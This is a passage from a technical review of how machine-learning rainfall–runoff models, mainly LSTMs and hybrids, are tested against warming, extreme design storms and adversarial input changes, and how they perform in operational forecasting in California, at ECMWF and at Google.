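The extra sunshine matters because warming a catchment does not by itself give it more sunlight. With radiation held at its historical level, 4 °C of warming would raise energy-based PET by a median of only 11.5%. If runoff falls by roughly the same percentage as PET rises, as it did between these pairs, warming alone should reduce runoff by about 11 or 12%. The national LSTM's 25% reduction is much closer to the difference in runoff between a cool catchment and a warm, sunny one.

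The network received radiation as an input, so it had the information it needed to separate the two effects. But the historical data gave it little reason to do so, since daily temperature and radiation had a median correlation of 0.85. An invented example shows the problem. Suppose the true water loss in millimetres per day is

loss = 0.1 × temperature + 0.1 × radiation

and that in the record the two inputs always have the same value, so that a 15 °C day has 15 units of radiation. Then the formula

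loss = 0.2 × temperature

fits every day perfectly, and no score on past data can tell the two apart. If the temperature rises by 4 °C and radiation stays the same, the true loss increases by 0.4 mm and the shortcut predicts 0.8 mm. The network needs examples in which temperature and radiation vary separately, or a constraint that tells it which one matters.

One can criticize the warming test for creating this separation artificially. Wi and Steinschneider acknowledge that they changed the relations among the inputs and that machine learning models often do badly after such a change. Their Great Lakes experiment also warmed the air without adding moisture, which is unrealistic. When air warms from 16 to 20 °C without gaining moisture, its relative humidity falls by more than a fifth, and an LSTM might reasonably respond to the drier air by predicting more evaporation.

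That can't be the whole explanation, because the national LSTM still predicted too large a loss when they adjusted humidity. Real climate change also separates temperature from sunshine. Projections show large, consistent increases in temperature and smaller or less certain changes in the other variables that control PET. A network that fails when only temperature rises will probably have some of the same trouble in a realistic future.

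Wi and Steinschneider suggest running future tests with weather from climate models, which keeps the inputs physically consistent. Testers would have to correct the climate models' biases carefully, because correcting each variable separately can break the relations between them. The same simulations could also provide training data. A modeller could combine observed flows with flows that a process-based model simulates for a future climate, where temperature and radiation are less closely linked. This could help the network learn their separate effects, although it would also learn the process-based model's errors.

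### Projections that agree and projections that don't

A Swiss study from December 2025 gives a more favourable picture. In *Assessing the stability of LSTM runoff projections in Switzerland under climate scenarios*, Courvoisier, Kraft and colleagues trained an LSTM on 96 catchments with little human influence, then used it to project runoff in 307 catchments to the end of the century under 14 high-emissions climate simulations. They compared the results with existing projections from PREVAH, a process-based model, driven by the same simulations.

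The LSTM had a median NSE of 0.75 on observed flows, against 0.72 for PREVAH. Both models projected wetter winters, drier summers and less annual runoff, with the largest declines at high elevations. Annual runoff from the two models had a correlation of about 0.95 in both 1991–2020 and 2071–2099. The LSTM generally predicted smaller seasonal changes but a slightly larger annual decline. Its lowest flows were also less severe. It predicted lower flood peaks almost everywhere, probably because an LSTM's output levels off in extreme rain.

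The result is good evidence that an LSTM can run for a century of simulated weather without drifting into absurd predictions, but weaker evidence that the predicted changes are right. A correlation measures whether the same years are wet and dry in both models, and it would be just as high if one model's predictions were 20% too low every year. The seasonal pattern is also easy to predict in the Alps, because it follows largely from snow melting earlier. In the public review of the paper by Courvoisier and colleagues, one referee argued that a network could capture the main patterns in these catchments from temperature alone.

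The same referee objected to PREVAH as a reference because its NSE on past flows was below 0.5 in some catchments. The two models had similar overall ranges of scores, but they may not have done well in the same places. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because PREVAH received radiation, humidity and wind as well as precipitation and temperature, which were the LSTM's only daily weather inputs. The LSTM could not distinguish a warmer day from a sunnier one, so the temperature shortcut could have contributed to its larger annual decline. Courvoisier and colleagues suggest instead that the LSTM may produce too little extra runoff in winter. Their experiment can't separate these explanations.

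They also cite two earlier comparisons with SWAT, another process-based model. Lee and colleagues (2020) found that an LSTM and SWAT projected similar trends for the Mekong. In South Korea's Yeongsan basin, Song and colleagues (2022) found that an LSTM with good historical scores projected a 13% decrease in runoff under high emissions, while SWAT projected an 18% increase. Those two projections differ too much for a water manager to plan for both with the same reservoir.

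The breadth of the training data may explain some of the differences between studies. Courvoisier and colleagues report that Natel de Moura and colleagues (2022) found that an LSTM's accuracy in Swiss catchments fell in unfamiliar wet or dry conditions, but recovered to the level of a simple bucket model when the training data covered a wider range of climates.

Martel, Brissette and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the adequacy of traditional hydrological models for climate change impact studies*, go further and argue that a network trained on a whole continent is better suited to climate studies than conventional models. They compared four conceptual models with two LSTMs in 148 catchments in north-eastern North America. They trained one LSTM only on those catchments, where mean annual temperature ranges from 0.5 to 11.1 °C. They trained the other on the same catchments plus 1,000 more,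 extending the range to −9.1 to 21.8 °C. With 6 °C of warming, the warmest of the 148 catchments would reach 17.1 °C, which is well above the regional LSTM's training range but within the continental one's.

The LSTMs responded to changes in climate differently from the conceptual models. Martel and colleagues favour the continental LSTM partly because of how its simulated flow responds to changes in precipitation, and partly because it did better in analogue catchments, whose present climate resembles the future climate of the study catchments. They also point out that conceptual models transfer poorly to other catchments, even in similar climates, so a network is not necessarily wrong when its results differ from those of conceptual models.

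This is a reasonable case for training on a wide range of climates, but it does not answer the objection about sunshine. All six models received only temperature, rainfall and snowfall as input. A warmer analogue catchment is usually also sunnier, so a network that relies on the temperature shortcut could still predict its flow very well.

### How reliable the expected answer is

Two models that agree about the future may share an error, because they often use the same precipitation data and climate simulations. The Swiss models also both relied on separate projections of how glaciers will shrink. A referee of the paper by Courvoisier and colleagues asked what we learn when two models trained on observations give similar results with simulated weather, since they might agree by chance. When models disagree, at least one must be wrong, but we don't know which. Either way, we need another reason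 to trust one of them.

In the warming test, that reason comes from physical theory, some parts of which are more certain than others. Conservation of water is beyond dispute. Strong evidence also shows that warming increases evapotranspiration where water is available. So if a network predicts that warming will increase runoff in a catchment without glaciers while rain stays the same, it is almost certainly wrong.

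The expected size of the decline depends on more assumptions. Energy-based formulas for PET include the right causes, but Wi and Steinschneider describe them as imperfect and partly empirical. The version they used also leaves out the effect of carbon dioxide on plants. The 6 to 9% estimate comes from three conceptual models calibrated on the past, which may convert PET into actual water loss incorrectly in a warmer climate. If the LSTM had predicted a 12% decline, there would be little reason to reject it.

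The 20% figure is harder to defend. The LSTM's insensitivity to the choice of PET formula would not by itself indicate a shortcut, since the network also received temperature and radiation and could have estimated evaporation from those. But its predicted loss matched those of process-based models in which temperature alone drives PET, and the comparison between warm and cool catchments explains how it could have learned that relationship. The evidence for a shortcut is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular value of the true loss.

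A model that passes a test has been checked only for the changes that test included. The PET-limited network responded plausibly to 4 °C of warming with unchanged precipitation. It could still respond badly to a decline in groundwater or to a shift in the season when most rain falls.

### Responses over a few days

Hydrologists can also test how a network responds to a brief change in one input. Bayati, Ameli and Razavi (2026), in *Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models*, do this to examine whether a network produces streamflow in a way that a hydrologist could defend, which they call functional realism. Their impulse response functions show how an isolated pulse of precipitation, temperature or PET changes the simulated flow over the following days. After a pulse of rain, for example, the flow should rise quickly and then recede.

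They applied the method to 672 catchments in the United States and Canada where an LSTM predicted flow well. In more than 70% of the catchments fed mainly by rain, a short rise in temperature increased the simulated flow, even without rain. With no snow to melt, a warm spell should dry the catchment and slowly reduce the flow. In these catchments, the temperature rise also increased the celerity, the speed at which a change in input reaches the river. In snowy catchments, the LSTM often attributed snowmelt to potential evapotranspiration (PET), although it depends mainly on temperature.

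These errors are the opposite of those in the Great Lakes, where the predicted water loss from warming was too large. The findings are compatible because they concern different time scales. A network might add water during a warm week and still remove too much over a permanently warmer century. The two errors could cancel in a long-term average, so a plausible annual total does not show that the daily responses are right.

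Bayati and colleagues suggest several possible causes. Temperature and flow may rise together in some seasons for unrelated reasons, or an important input may be missing. The training data also mix snowy and rainy catchments, so a network may apply what it learned about snowmelt to places without snow. Possible remedies include changing the inputs and accounting for catchment type during training. The longer account of the work, *Evaluating The Functional Realism Of Deep Learning Rainfall-Runoff Models*, recommends the method for screening models. It also warns that learning from correlations can make forecasts less reliable in extreme weather as well as in a changed climate, so the problem could affect forecasts today.

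A river's short-term responses are easier to test than its response to long-term warming, because its record contains many of them. In *Assessing behavior and performance of deep learning models using dynamic fingerprints*, Kirchner (2026) proposes using the same statistical method to estimate how flow responds to rain in the observations and in the model's output, then comparing the two. The estimated response can vary with the intensity of the rain and the wetness of the catchment. Kirchner wants modellers to apply this comparison to conventional models too, since they also calibrate and test those almost entirely on how closely simulated flow matches observed flow.

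This means the expected response to rain can be measured. The response to temperature is harder to measure because warm spells tend to be sunny and dry. An analyst who estimates the effect of temperature from the record has to untangle the same correlated causes that the networks failed to separate.

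## Testing a learned model with storms beyond the record

An engineer who sizes a spillway has to plan for a storm that may be larger than any on record. Hydrologists test how learned models handle such storms in two ways.

In a withheld-flood test, modelers train the model without the years that had the largest floods, then use it to predict those floods. Because the floods really happened, the modelers can measure the error. But the test can't go beyond the largest flood on record, and it puts the model at a disadvantage, because a model built for actual use would be trained on those years too.

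In a design-storm test, the tester keeps the large floods in the training data and then feeds the trained model storms larger than any observed. A design storm is an amount of rain with a stated duration and return period, which engineers estimate from rainfall statistics. The tester can make the storm as large as necessary, but no gauge has measured the flood it would cause, so the tester can only judge whether the model's response is plausible, as in the warming test.

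### Floods withheld from training

Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, ran a withheld-flood test on 498 US catchments:

1. They fitted a probability distribution to each river's annual peaks, which gave every year's largest flood a return period.
2. They trained the models on years whose largest flood had a return period of five years or less.
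3. They tested the models on years from 1996 to 2014 with rarer floods.
4. They also removed the year before each withheld year from training, because an LSTM reads 365 days of weather for each prediction.

The table gives median results for the test years. A negative bias means that the model predicted too little water.

| Model | NSE | Bias in the highest 2% of flows |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.81 | −17% |
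| Mass-conserving LSTM | 0.77 | −24% |
| National Water Model (process-based) | 0.67 | −20% |
| Sacramento (conceptual) | 0.66 | −31% |

The NSE values are high partly because flow varies more in years with large floods, so the bias is a better guide to how hard these years were to predict. In an ordinary test with no floods withheld, the LSTM underestimated the highest flows by 7% and the Sacramento model underestimated them by 16%. Both figures roughly doubled in the withheld-flood test, although the two tests cover different sets of years.

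The LSTM also had the smallest average error in annual flood peaks, except for floods with return periods of 25 to 100 years, where the National Water Model did slightly better. That comparison favours the National Water Model, because NOAA had calibrated it on data from 2009 to 2013, which overlap with the test period, and had not removed the large floods.

This is good evidence that a learned model need not fail as soon as a flood exceeds the local record. But most of the withheld floods were not very extreme. In 1,260 of the 1,620 test years across all catchments, the largest flood had a return period of 5 to 25 years. The threshold also differed between rivers. A five-year flood in a wet catchment can produce more runoff per square kilometre than a 100-year flood in a dry one, so a flood that was new for its own river was often within the range of the training data as a whole.

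Frame and colleagues had expected the mass-conserving network to do better than the standard LSTM in unfamiliar storms, because a standard LSTM can discard excess water. Instead, the mass-conserving network did worse. They argue that a constraint only narrows the range of functions a network can represent, so it helps only if it guides the training towards a better one. Many functions can fit the recorded floods equally well but give different predictions for larger ones, so a constraint could still be useful for extrapolation. Conservation of mass is a weak constraint for this purpose, though, because it doesn't determine how quickly the water reaches the river.

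### Hybrids and the largest peaks

Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, repeated the test with a hybrid in which an LSTM sets the parameters of the conceptual model HBV. They used the same five-year threshold in 531 US catchments, which gave 9,489 catchment-years for training, 3,429 for testing and 5,136 as buffers between the two.

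The LSTM had the best median NSE over the whole test period, and it predicted flood peaks slightly better than the hybrid for return periods up to 25 years. For rarer floods, the LSTM, the hybrid and HBV on its own did about equally badly, with typical errors approaching 60% of the peak. When Acuña Espinoza and colleagues retrained the networks from different random starting weights, the results changed by more than the difference between the LSTM and the hybrid.

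The hybrid had a small advantage in the most extreme cases. All three models underestimated the highest flows in the dataset, but the hybrid and HBV produced higher peaks than the LSTM, whose predictions never exceeded 78.9 mm per day. The LSTM's equations capped its predictions at 83.9 mm per day. In the Pacific Northwest, seven of the ten catchments with the largest errors had floods above that cap.

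The hybrid has no such cap, but it has other problems. HBV passes all rain through stores that drain gradually, which flattens sudden peaks. The LSTM could speed up the flow by changing one of HBV's parameters, but in heavy storms that parameter reached the limit of its permitted range. In two Oregon catchments, the recorded river flow during the flood exceeded the recorded rainfall. Either the rainfall figures were too low or melting snow added water that HBV did not simulate.

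A later hybrid, described in *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation* (Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues, 2026), addresses the missing fast route. It lets stored water leave HBV more quickly and adds a direct path to the river for rain that falls too fast to soak in. These changes raised the median NSE only from 0.706 to 0.710, but they reduced the error in flood peaks of every rarity. An hourly LSTM had a higher NSE, at 0.726, but its typical peak error was 59% in floods with a return period of more than 100 years. The hybrid's error in those floods was about a third lower.

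These results favour the hybrid for rare floods, but they come from an ordinary split by date that did not deliberately withhold floods from training. The two models also used different weather datasets, so better rainfall data may explain part of the hybrid's advantage.

### Why an LSTM has a highest possible prediction

An LSTM calculates runoff as a weighted sum of the numbers in its hidden state, *h*, plus a constant called the bias, *b*:

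scaled runoff = *b* + *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ

Each *h* lies between −1 and 1, because it is a tanh value multiplied by an output gate between 0 and 1. A term with a positive weight is largest when *h* is close to 1, and a term with a negative weight is largest when *h* is close to −1. In both cases the term stays below the absolute value of its weight, which gives the limit that Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, derive:

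scaled runoff < *b* + |*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|

Modellers usually subtract the mean from the runoff data and divide by the standard deviation before training, so they have to reverse this to get the cap in millimetres. Suppose a tiny network has weights of 3 and 2 and a bias of 0.5, and the training data have a mean of 2 mm per day and a standard deviation of 5 mm. The scaled limit is 0.5 + 3 + 2 = 5.5, and the cap is

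2 + 5 × 5.5 = 29.5 mm per day

No storm can make this network predict more than its cap. Its response also flattens well before the cap, which is called saturation. If the output gate is fully open, raising the first memory entry from 0 to 2 adds 14.5 mm per day to the prediction, but raising it from 2 to 4 adds only another 0.5 mm per day.

The cap depends on the training data, because matching larger floods requires larger weights. Kratzert and colleagues compared one LSTM trained on 531 US catchments with 531 LSTMs trained on one catchment each. In the test decade, 10 observed flows exceeded the shared network's cap, while more than 6,000 exceeded the caps of the separate networks. Adding memory cells would also raise the cap if the weights were random, but Klotz, Baste and colleagues (2025) point out in *The relationship between theoretical maximum prediction limits of the LSTM and network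 size* that training complicates this relationship.

Anyone with a network's weights can calculate its cap without running a simulation. If a spillway must withstand a flood above that cap, the network is unsuitable for designing it, however high its NSE.

### Design storms in Switzerland

Baste and colleagues trained an LSTM and an HBV hybrid on 196 Swiss catchments, then tested both models with design storms in 25 catchments that had a suitable weather station in or nearby. They picked 201 dates in the test years with very heavy rain, between 34 and 139 mm in a day, and replaced that rain with the design storms. The storms had return periods of 50, 100 and 300 years and lasted one, three or five days.

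The LSTM's cap averaged 73 mm per day across five networks. The training data contained 66 days above that cap, including a flood of 183 mm per day. Training went through all of those days 20 times, but the finished network still could not reproduce them.

In the tests, the LSTM did not reach its cap. Its highest prediction was 60 mm per day, for a one-day storm of 304 mm at Magliaso-Ponte in southern Switzerland. Baste and colleagues then tried up to 1,000 mm of rain a day for three and five days. The largest five-day total, 5,000 mm, is more than the Swiss record for a whole year, 4,173 mm. The prediction still didn't exceed 60 mm per day.

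The table shows how much the rain and the predicted peaks grew between the 50-year and the 300-year storm.

| Events | Rain | LSTM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three with the most runoff | +39% | +6% | +51% |
| The one with the most runoff in each of the 25 catchments | +43% | +25% | +48% |

In the LSTM's simulations, the share of rain that ran off fell as the storms got larger. Hydrologists generally expect the share to rise or at least stay the same, because saturated ground can't absorb more water. The hybrid's peak flows grew roughly in proportion to the rain, because HBV's stores release a fixed fraction of their contents.

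The hybrid's response is more plausible, but nobody knows whether its predicted peaks were right. Its highest prediction was 144 mm per day, also below the largest flood in the training data. If a real catchment sheds a growing share of the rain, the hybrid will underestimate the flood too.

Ordinary validation did not reveal the LSTM's weakness. The LSTM had a median NSE of 0.84 on observed weather, compared with 0.79 for the hybrid. It was also more accurate on the 201 test events when both models were given the observed rain. The two models differed less in the three-day and five-day storms, which bring less rain each day. In catchments that produce little runoff, the LSTM showed little sign of a limit.

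### How the gates keep out the rain

Saturation seems to be only part of the explanation, because many of the 64 memory cells were not saturated even in the largest storms. Baste and colleagues counted a cell as saturated if the tanh of its memory was at least 0.9 or at most −0.9. In one-day storms, no more than about three-quarters of the cells reached either threshold, even at 1,000 mm, and the number hardly changed between the 50-year and the 300-year storm.

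Part of the reason is that an LSTM can take in only a limited amount of information each day. The new information lies between −1 and 1 even before the input gate reduces it, so one day of rain always adds less than 1 to any memory entry. An entry that starts at 0.5 can't pass 1.5 after a one-day storm but could approach 3.5 after a three-day storm. This fits the results for Pollegio-Campagna, where at most 32 cells were saturated in the one-day storms and at most 52 in the three-day storms.

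Heavy rain can also close the input gate. Suppose a network has learned the gate

*i* = sigmoid(2 − 0.5 × *r*)

where *r* is the day's rain in standard deviations above the mean. When *r* is 4, the gate is half open. When *r* is 12, the gate is only 2% open, so hardly any of the storm gets into that memory entry. The training data may contain too few storms of that size to correct the mistake.

Baste and colleagues found that in most of the one-day design storms, the input gate filtered out the new rain or the forget gate discarded most of what the network had stored. The network could then lose its record of how wet the catchment already was, and that wetness affects how much of the storm's rain runs off.

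### Attempts to raise the limit

Baste and colleagues tried larger networks, more training data, a different training objective and a different kind of gate. The table gives the results in millimetres per day.

| Network | Cap | Highest prediction | Largest flood in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 64 cells, Swiss data | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| 256 cells, Swiss data | 120 | About 75 | 183 |
| 64 cells, Swiss and US data | 115 | 84 | 299 |
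| 256 cells, Swiss and US data | About 194 | 110 | 299 |
| 64 cells, extra penalty for the largest error | Over 100 | 63 | 183 |
| 64 cells, exponential gates | 66 | 52 | 183 |

The model with more cells and more data worked best, but its highest prediction was still far below the largest flood in its training data. The share of rain that ran off also kept shrinking as the storms grew.

The extra penalty addresses a weakness of training on squared errors. Only about 0.01% of the days in the Swiss training data were above the original cap, so a network can miss all of them and still have a low average error. Penalizing the largest error raised the cap but barely changed the predictions for the design storms, and it lowered the median NSE from 0.84 to 0.75.

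The exponential gates come from a newer network called the sLSTM. They have no fixed upper limit, so they should pass on more of the signal from an extreme storm. But the sLSTM needs extra calculations to keep its memory from growing too large, and these limit the output again. Baste and colleagues also tried replacing the tanh function with one that has no upper limit, but this made training unstable.

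They still think a better training method could solve the problem, because an LSTM can in principle learn larger weights. Larger weights could raise the cap, but raising the cap did not raise the predictions by nearly as much. Until a retrained network passes a design-storm test, a designer has better reason to use a model without a cap.

### What a design storm can and cannot show

A real storm brings cloud and often a change in temperature as well as rain. Baste and colleagues changed only the rain, so the LSTM received a 300-year storm together with the sunshine, temperature and snow of a less extreme day. They acknowledge that this breaks the links between the inputs, and that they can't fully separate the LSTM's response to extreme rain from its response to an unnatural combination of inputs. They reduced the problem by choosing days that already had heavy rain.

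This caveat applies to the behaviour of the gates and the shrinking share of runoff, since both depend on all the inputs together. The cap still holds for any weather because it follows from the weights. As with the warming test, complete simulated weather would avoid the problem.

In *HydroTuring*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) turned the design-storm test into a pass-or-fail check that anyone can run. Their software generates artificial weather, multiplies the largest storm by 2, 5 and 10, and compares the runoff with the original storm's. To pass, a model must turn at least 10% of the added rain into runoff, and the added runoff must not exceed the added rain by more than a small tolerance. A publicly released LSTM for flood forecasting failed because it turned only 35 of 526 mm of added rain into runoff. The 10% minimum is lenient, since a simple bucket model that conserves water exactly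 released at least 56% of the added rain.

One storm is not enough for such a test. Li and colleagues built a deliberately faulty model that can't produce more than 25 mm of runoff a day and ran it with ten sets of generated weather. The faulty model still passed the test with four of the ten, so the researchers require a model to pass with three sets.

The storm test is one of 37 in the collection, which also covers energy and the movement of water in channels. Process-based models passed 76% of the tests that applied to them, and AI-based models passed 74%. This comparison is weak evidence about learned models in general, because five of the seven AI-based models were versions of the same mass-conserving network.

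### Small changes chosen to do the most damage

A model should also cope with small errors in its weather data. Changes to an image too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misread a stop sign. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Hydrological Models* (2026) reports a test for similar sensitivity in an LSTM and HBV across 1,347 German catchments.

An adversarial test looks for the most harmful change of a given size. For each day's precipitation, temperature and potential evapotranspiration (PET), a computer works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would increase the model's error. It then moves the value in that direction by a fixed amount:

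changed input = original input ± 0.2

The amount is in millimetres for precipitation and PET and in °C for temperature, and negative values of precipitation or PET are set to zero. The computer makes a separate set of changes for each of the two models, aimed at that model's weaknesses.

| Measure | LSTM | HBV |
|---|---|---|
| Median KGE with the original weather | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Median KGE with the changed weather | 0.73 | 0.52 |
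| Median drop where the original KGE was 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.117 |
| Median drop where the original KGE was 0 to 0.5 | 0.115 | 0.220 |

The LSTM lost less accuracy than HBV, even among catchments where the two started with similar scores. Its median score with the changed weather was still higher than HBV's with the original weather. In both models, the error usually grew in proportion to the change, up to the largest tested (0.5), and sudden failures were rare. Both were more sensitive in dry catchments.

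The test is harsher than the figure of 0.2 suggests. Typical errors in the German data are larger, at 1 to 2 mm per day for precipitation and about 0.6 °C for temperature, but they partly cancel out over time, while adversarial changes can accumulate. An extra 0.2 mm of rain every day would total 73 mm in a year. The LSTM's good result is therefore reassuring for forecasters worried about faulty or manipulated weather data.

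But a less sensitive model is not always better. A model that ignored the weather altogether would pass the adversarial test perfectly, and nobody knows how much the real rivers would have responded to the changed weather. The test also stays close to recorded conditions, where even a network with a cap on its output can respond normally. An LSTM that reacts too weakly to extra rain could therefore do well in the test and still badly underestimate the flood that a spillway has to withstand.

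## Running a model in service and noticing when it fails

Tests before release can't cover every condition a model will be used in, so the people who run it have to keep checking it. California's Department of Water Resources had no formal process for doing this in 2021, when its runoff forecasts were far too high.

### California's 2021 water supply forecasts

Much of California's water falls as mountain snow in winter and reaches the rivers in spring and summer. Every month from February to May, the department forecasts how much runoff each major catchment will produce from April to July. It publishes a median forecast and a range that should contain the actual runoff 80% of the time.

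According to the California State Auditor's *Department of Water Resources* (2023), the department used a statistical equation fitted to past precipitation, snow and runoff. Staff generally entered historical medians for the rest of the season. The equation did not represent the physical storage or flow of water, so it counts as a learned model, though it is far simpler than an LSTM.

In 2021, the Sacramento and San Joaquin regions produced 3.5 million acre-feet of runoff from April to July (an acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres). The median forecasts were much higher:

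| Forecast month | Median forecast (million acre-feet) | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| February | 7.0 | 100% |
| March | 6.0 | 71% |
| April | 5.7 | 63% |
| May | 4.0 | 14% |

Even the bottom of the April range was 385,000 acre-feet too high. The snowpack had reached about 60% of average, but dry soil absorbed much of the meltwater. The equation had no input for soil moisture, so the dry soil was a concept shift for this model, in which the same snow produced less runoff. A model with soil-moisture data would have received an unusual input and might have responded to it.

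The law required some water managers to act on these forecasts. El Dorado Irrigation District's hydroelectric licence ties the minimum flow below its dams to the department's median forecasts. The April overestimate raised that minimum. The district's director of operations estimated that the higher minimum kept the district from storing 925 acre-feet of water, about a year's supply for 2,750 households.

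The department also uses its median forecasts to classify each year on a scale from wet to critical, and the class affects how much water the big state and federal reservoirs must release to protect the Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta. Because 2020 had been dry too, 2021 was already classed as critical in February, and the error did not change that. If 2020 had been wetter, the error could have forced the reservoirs to release water that needed to stay in storage.

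### The warnings and the department's reply

In 2008, the department wrote that it could no longer rely on historical patterns alone and would need new forecasting tools. In 2010, it hired the US Geological Survey to develop new models for some catchments. In 2018, its staff reported that errors had grown in most catchments since 1997, possibly because of climate change. The department abandoned the new models in 2019 because they were taking too long and were too complex to run.

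A more specific warning came in March 2021. Department staff asked the federal California Nevada River Forecast Center why its forecasts were so much lower than theirs, and the centre said the difference was probably because its model accounted for abnormally dry soil. The department struggled to adjust its own forecast because its equation had no input for soil data.

The centre's model was better, but it also overestimated the 2021 runoff. From 2017 to 2021, its first forecast each year had about the same average error as the department's, and its later ones were more accurate. Turlock Irrigation District also used a model with additional climate data, but its forecasts were not consistently better than the department's. Adding the missing input would therefore have helped the department correct its forecast sooner, but probably not make an accurate one in February.

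The auditor also criticized how the department judged its forecasts. The department's formal goal was for actual runoff to fall within the forecast's 80% range, but a wide range can meet that goal and still be of little use. In February 2021, the range for the San Joaquin Valley covered three water-year classes, from critical to below normal.

In its reply, the department denied being slow to account for climate change. It argued that new tools take time to develop and that more paperwork would not help, but agreed to set up a formal evaluation of its forecasts. The point about new tools is fair, given the failed attempt that began in 2010. But scoring old forecasts requires only the forecasts and the measured runoff, so the department could have done that years earlier.

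### What California has changed

By early 2022, the California Department of Water Resources had refitted its equations to the years 1991–2020 instead of 1966–2015. It has since added six-to-ten-day weather outlooks and, in key catchments, a snow model called iSnobal, according to *DWR Continues to Improve Forecasting as Spring Heats up in California*. It also publishes checks of its past forecasts on a public web page.

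Replacing the statistical method has been slower. The California Legislature's analysis of *SB 224* (2025) reports that as of May 2024 the department had fully set up its verification process but expected the new model to take another five to ten years because of budget constraints. The bill would have set a deadline of January 2027 and required the department to publish its criteria for deciding when the model was ready.

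Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He wrote in his veto message (California State Senate, *Governor's Vetoes*, 2025) that the department had reported in detail on how it had carried out the auditor's recommendations, and that the audit had found no unnecessary release of water. The second claim overstates the finding, because the auditor had said the department's records were too thin to judge some of the releases. The veto stood (CalMatters, *SB 224*), and the California State Auditor's *Recommendations Not Fully Implemented After One Year* (2026) still listed one recommendation to the department as unfinished in August 2026.

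The spring of 2026 brought another early melt. On 9 March, the California Department of Water Resources (2026) forecast April–July runoff at 67% of average statewide. The forecast included up to ten days of predicted weather and assumed historical median conditions after that, so for most of the season it still depended on the past record. The California-Nevada River Forecast Center's *Water Resources Update* (2026) reports that the centre's forecast for the Central Valley dropped from 97% of average in mid-February to 54% in mid-March, as the snow melted early and little rain fell.

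A February forecast can therefore prove too high even when the model is sound. To find the cause, the operator can rerun the same model after the season with the weather that occurred. If the error disappears, it came from the weather forecast. If it remains, the model has the wrong relation between weather and runoff, or the data are faulty.

### Trained on reconstructed weather, run on forecasts

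Researchers usually train river models on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. But predicting next week's flow requires weather forecasts, whose errors grow with each day ahead. Even a one-day forecast can have different biases from the reanalysis. If the forecast tends to give more rain than the reanalysis for the same storms, a network trained on the reanalysis will predict too much runoff.

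In *AIFL*, Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026) measured this mismatch for forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) by comparing the distribution of rain on wet days in the forecasts with that in the reanalysis. In the typical catchment, the difference was 4.5% of the average wet-day rain, but it exceeded 11.9% in a tenth of catchments and reached 64% in the worst. The largest differences were mostly in Africa and South America.

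Their streamflow model, AIFL, is an LSTM that reads 180 days of weather and 203 catchment attributes. They trained it in two stages, so that it could first learn from a long record and then adapt to the forecasts:

| Stage | Weather data | Years | Catchments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Reanalysis | 1980–2019 | 18,588 |
| Fine-tuning | One-day forecasts | 2016–2019 | 2,010 |
| Test | One-day forecasts | 2021 to September 2024 | 2,003 |

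Fine-tuning continues the training on new data. All the network's weights could change, but the researchers started with a quarter of the original learning rate to limit how much the new training overwrote the old. On the Hokitika River in New Zealand, where the rainfall forecasts were too high, the pre-trained network consistently overestimated the flow, and fine-tuning largely corrected this.

In the test years, AIFL had a median NSE of 0.53 and a median modified KGE of 0.66. A network trained only on the forecasts scored 0.65 on the modified KGE, and one trained on a random mixture of forecasts and reanalysis scored 0.60. The two-stage method therefore did slightly better than training on the forecasts alone, probably because the first stage drew on many more rivers and years.

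Fine-tuning raised the mean KGE from 0.21 to 0.44 by fixing some very bad predictions, but it slightly lowered the median. The score improved in only 45% of catchments and fell by more than 0.1 in 23%. An agency responsible for a river in that 23% would have been better off with the pre-trained network.

These scores also show AIFL at its best, because the weather inputs in the main test were all forecast one day ahead. With ten-day forecasts, the median KGE dropped to 0.22. Beyond five days, the median NSE was negative, meaning AIFL typically did worse than predicting the mean flow every day. The volume and variability of the predicted flow stayed about right, but the timing did not.

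Developers can look for such problems before release by testing with archived forecasts or with reforecasts, which a weather agency produces by running its current model on past dates. *HydroDiffusion* (2025) uses NOAA reforecasts for its forecasting experiments in 531 US catchments.

### AIFL's flood alarms

A forecaster needs a threshold for raising a flood alarm, such as the flow of a five-year flood. Taccari and colleagues tried one threshold calculated from AIFL's own simulations, which tend to underestimate large floods, and another from the gauge record. They counted an alarm as correct only if the flood occurred on exactly the predicted day.

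| Return period | Floods detected, AIFL's threshold | False alarms, AIFL's threshold | Floods detected, gauge threshold | False alarms, gauge threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 31% | 16% | 46% | 59% |
| 5 years | 14% | 14% | 35% | 63% |
| 10 years | 0% | 0% | 25% | 71% |
| 20 years | 0% | 0% | 0% | 88% |

The false-alarm columns give the share of alarms that were wrong. The same network seems to raise few alarms or too many depending on the threshold, and it detects rare floods poorly at either threshold.

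ECMWF's *AIFL* (2026), an article for general readers, reports no false alarms for floods with return periods up to 50 years, but the detailed results contradict this for the more common floods. For floods with return periods of ten years or more, AIFL had no false alarms with its own thresholds, but it also detected no floods, so it can't have raised any alarms. Anyone scoring a warning system needs to count both false alarms and detected floods.

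AIFL gave useful warning of the flood that Storm Henk caused at Straimont, Belgium, in January 2024, with a clear signal six days before the peak. ECMWF calls this roughly a 20-year flood based on AIFL's thresholds, but by the gauge record it was close to a five-year flood. One of the earlier forecasts missed the peak because the weather forecast it used had too little rain.

### Google's global flood forecasts

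Google runs a second global system that uses a learned model. Nearing and colleagues introduced it in *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (2024), which set a benchmark for predicting floods on rivers without gauges. They trained the network on data from 5,680 gauges. It combines rainfall data from reanalysis, weather forecasts, rain gauges and satellites, so an error in one source won't necessarily ruin the prediction. It also predicts a range of possible flows, whereas AIFL predicts a single value.

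Taccari and colleagues compared AIFL with Google's published predictions at 1,218 gauges for 2021 to 2024. This is an outside evaluation of Google's model, though by the developers of a rival one.

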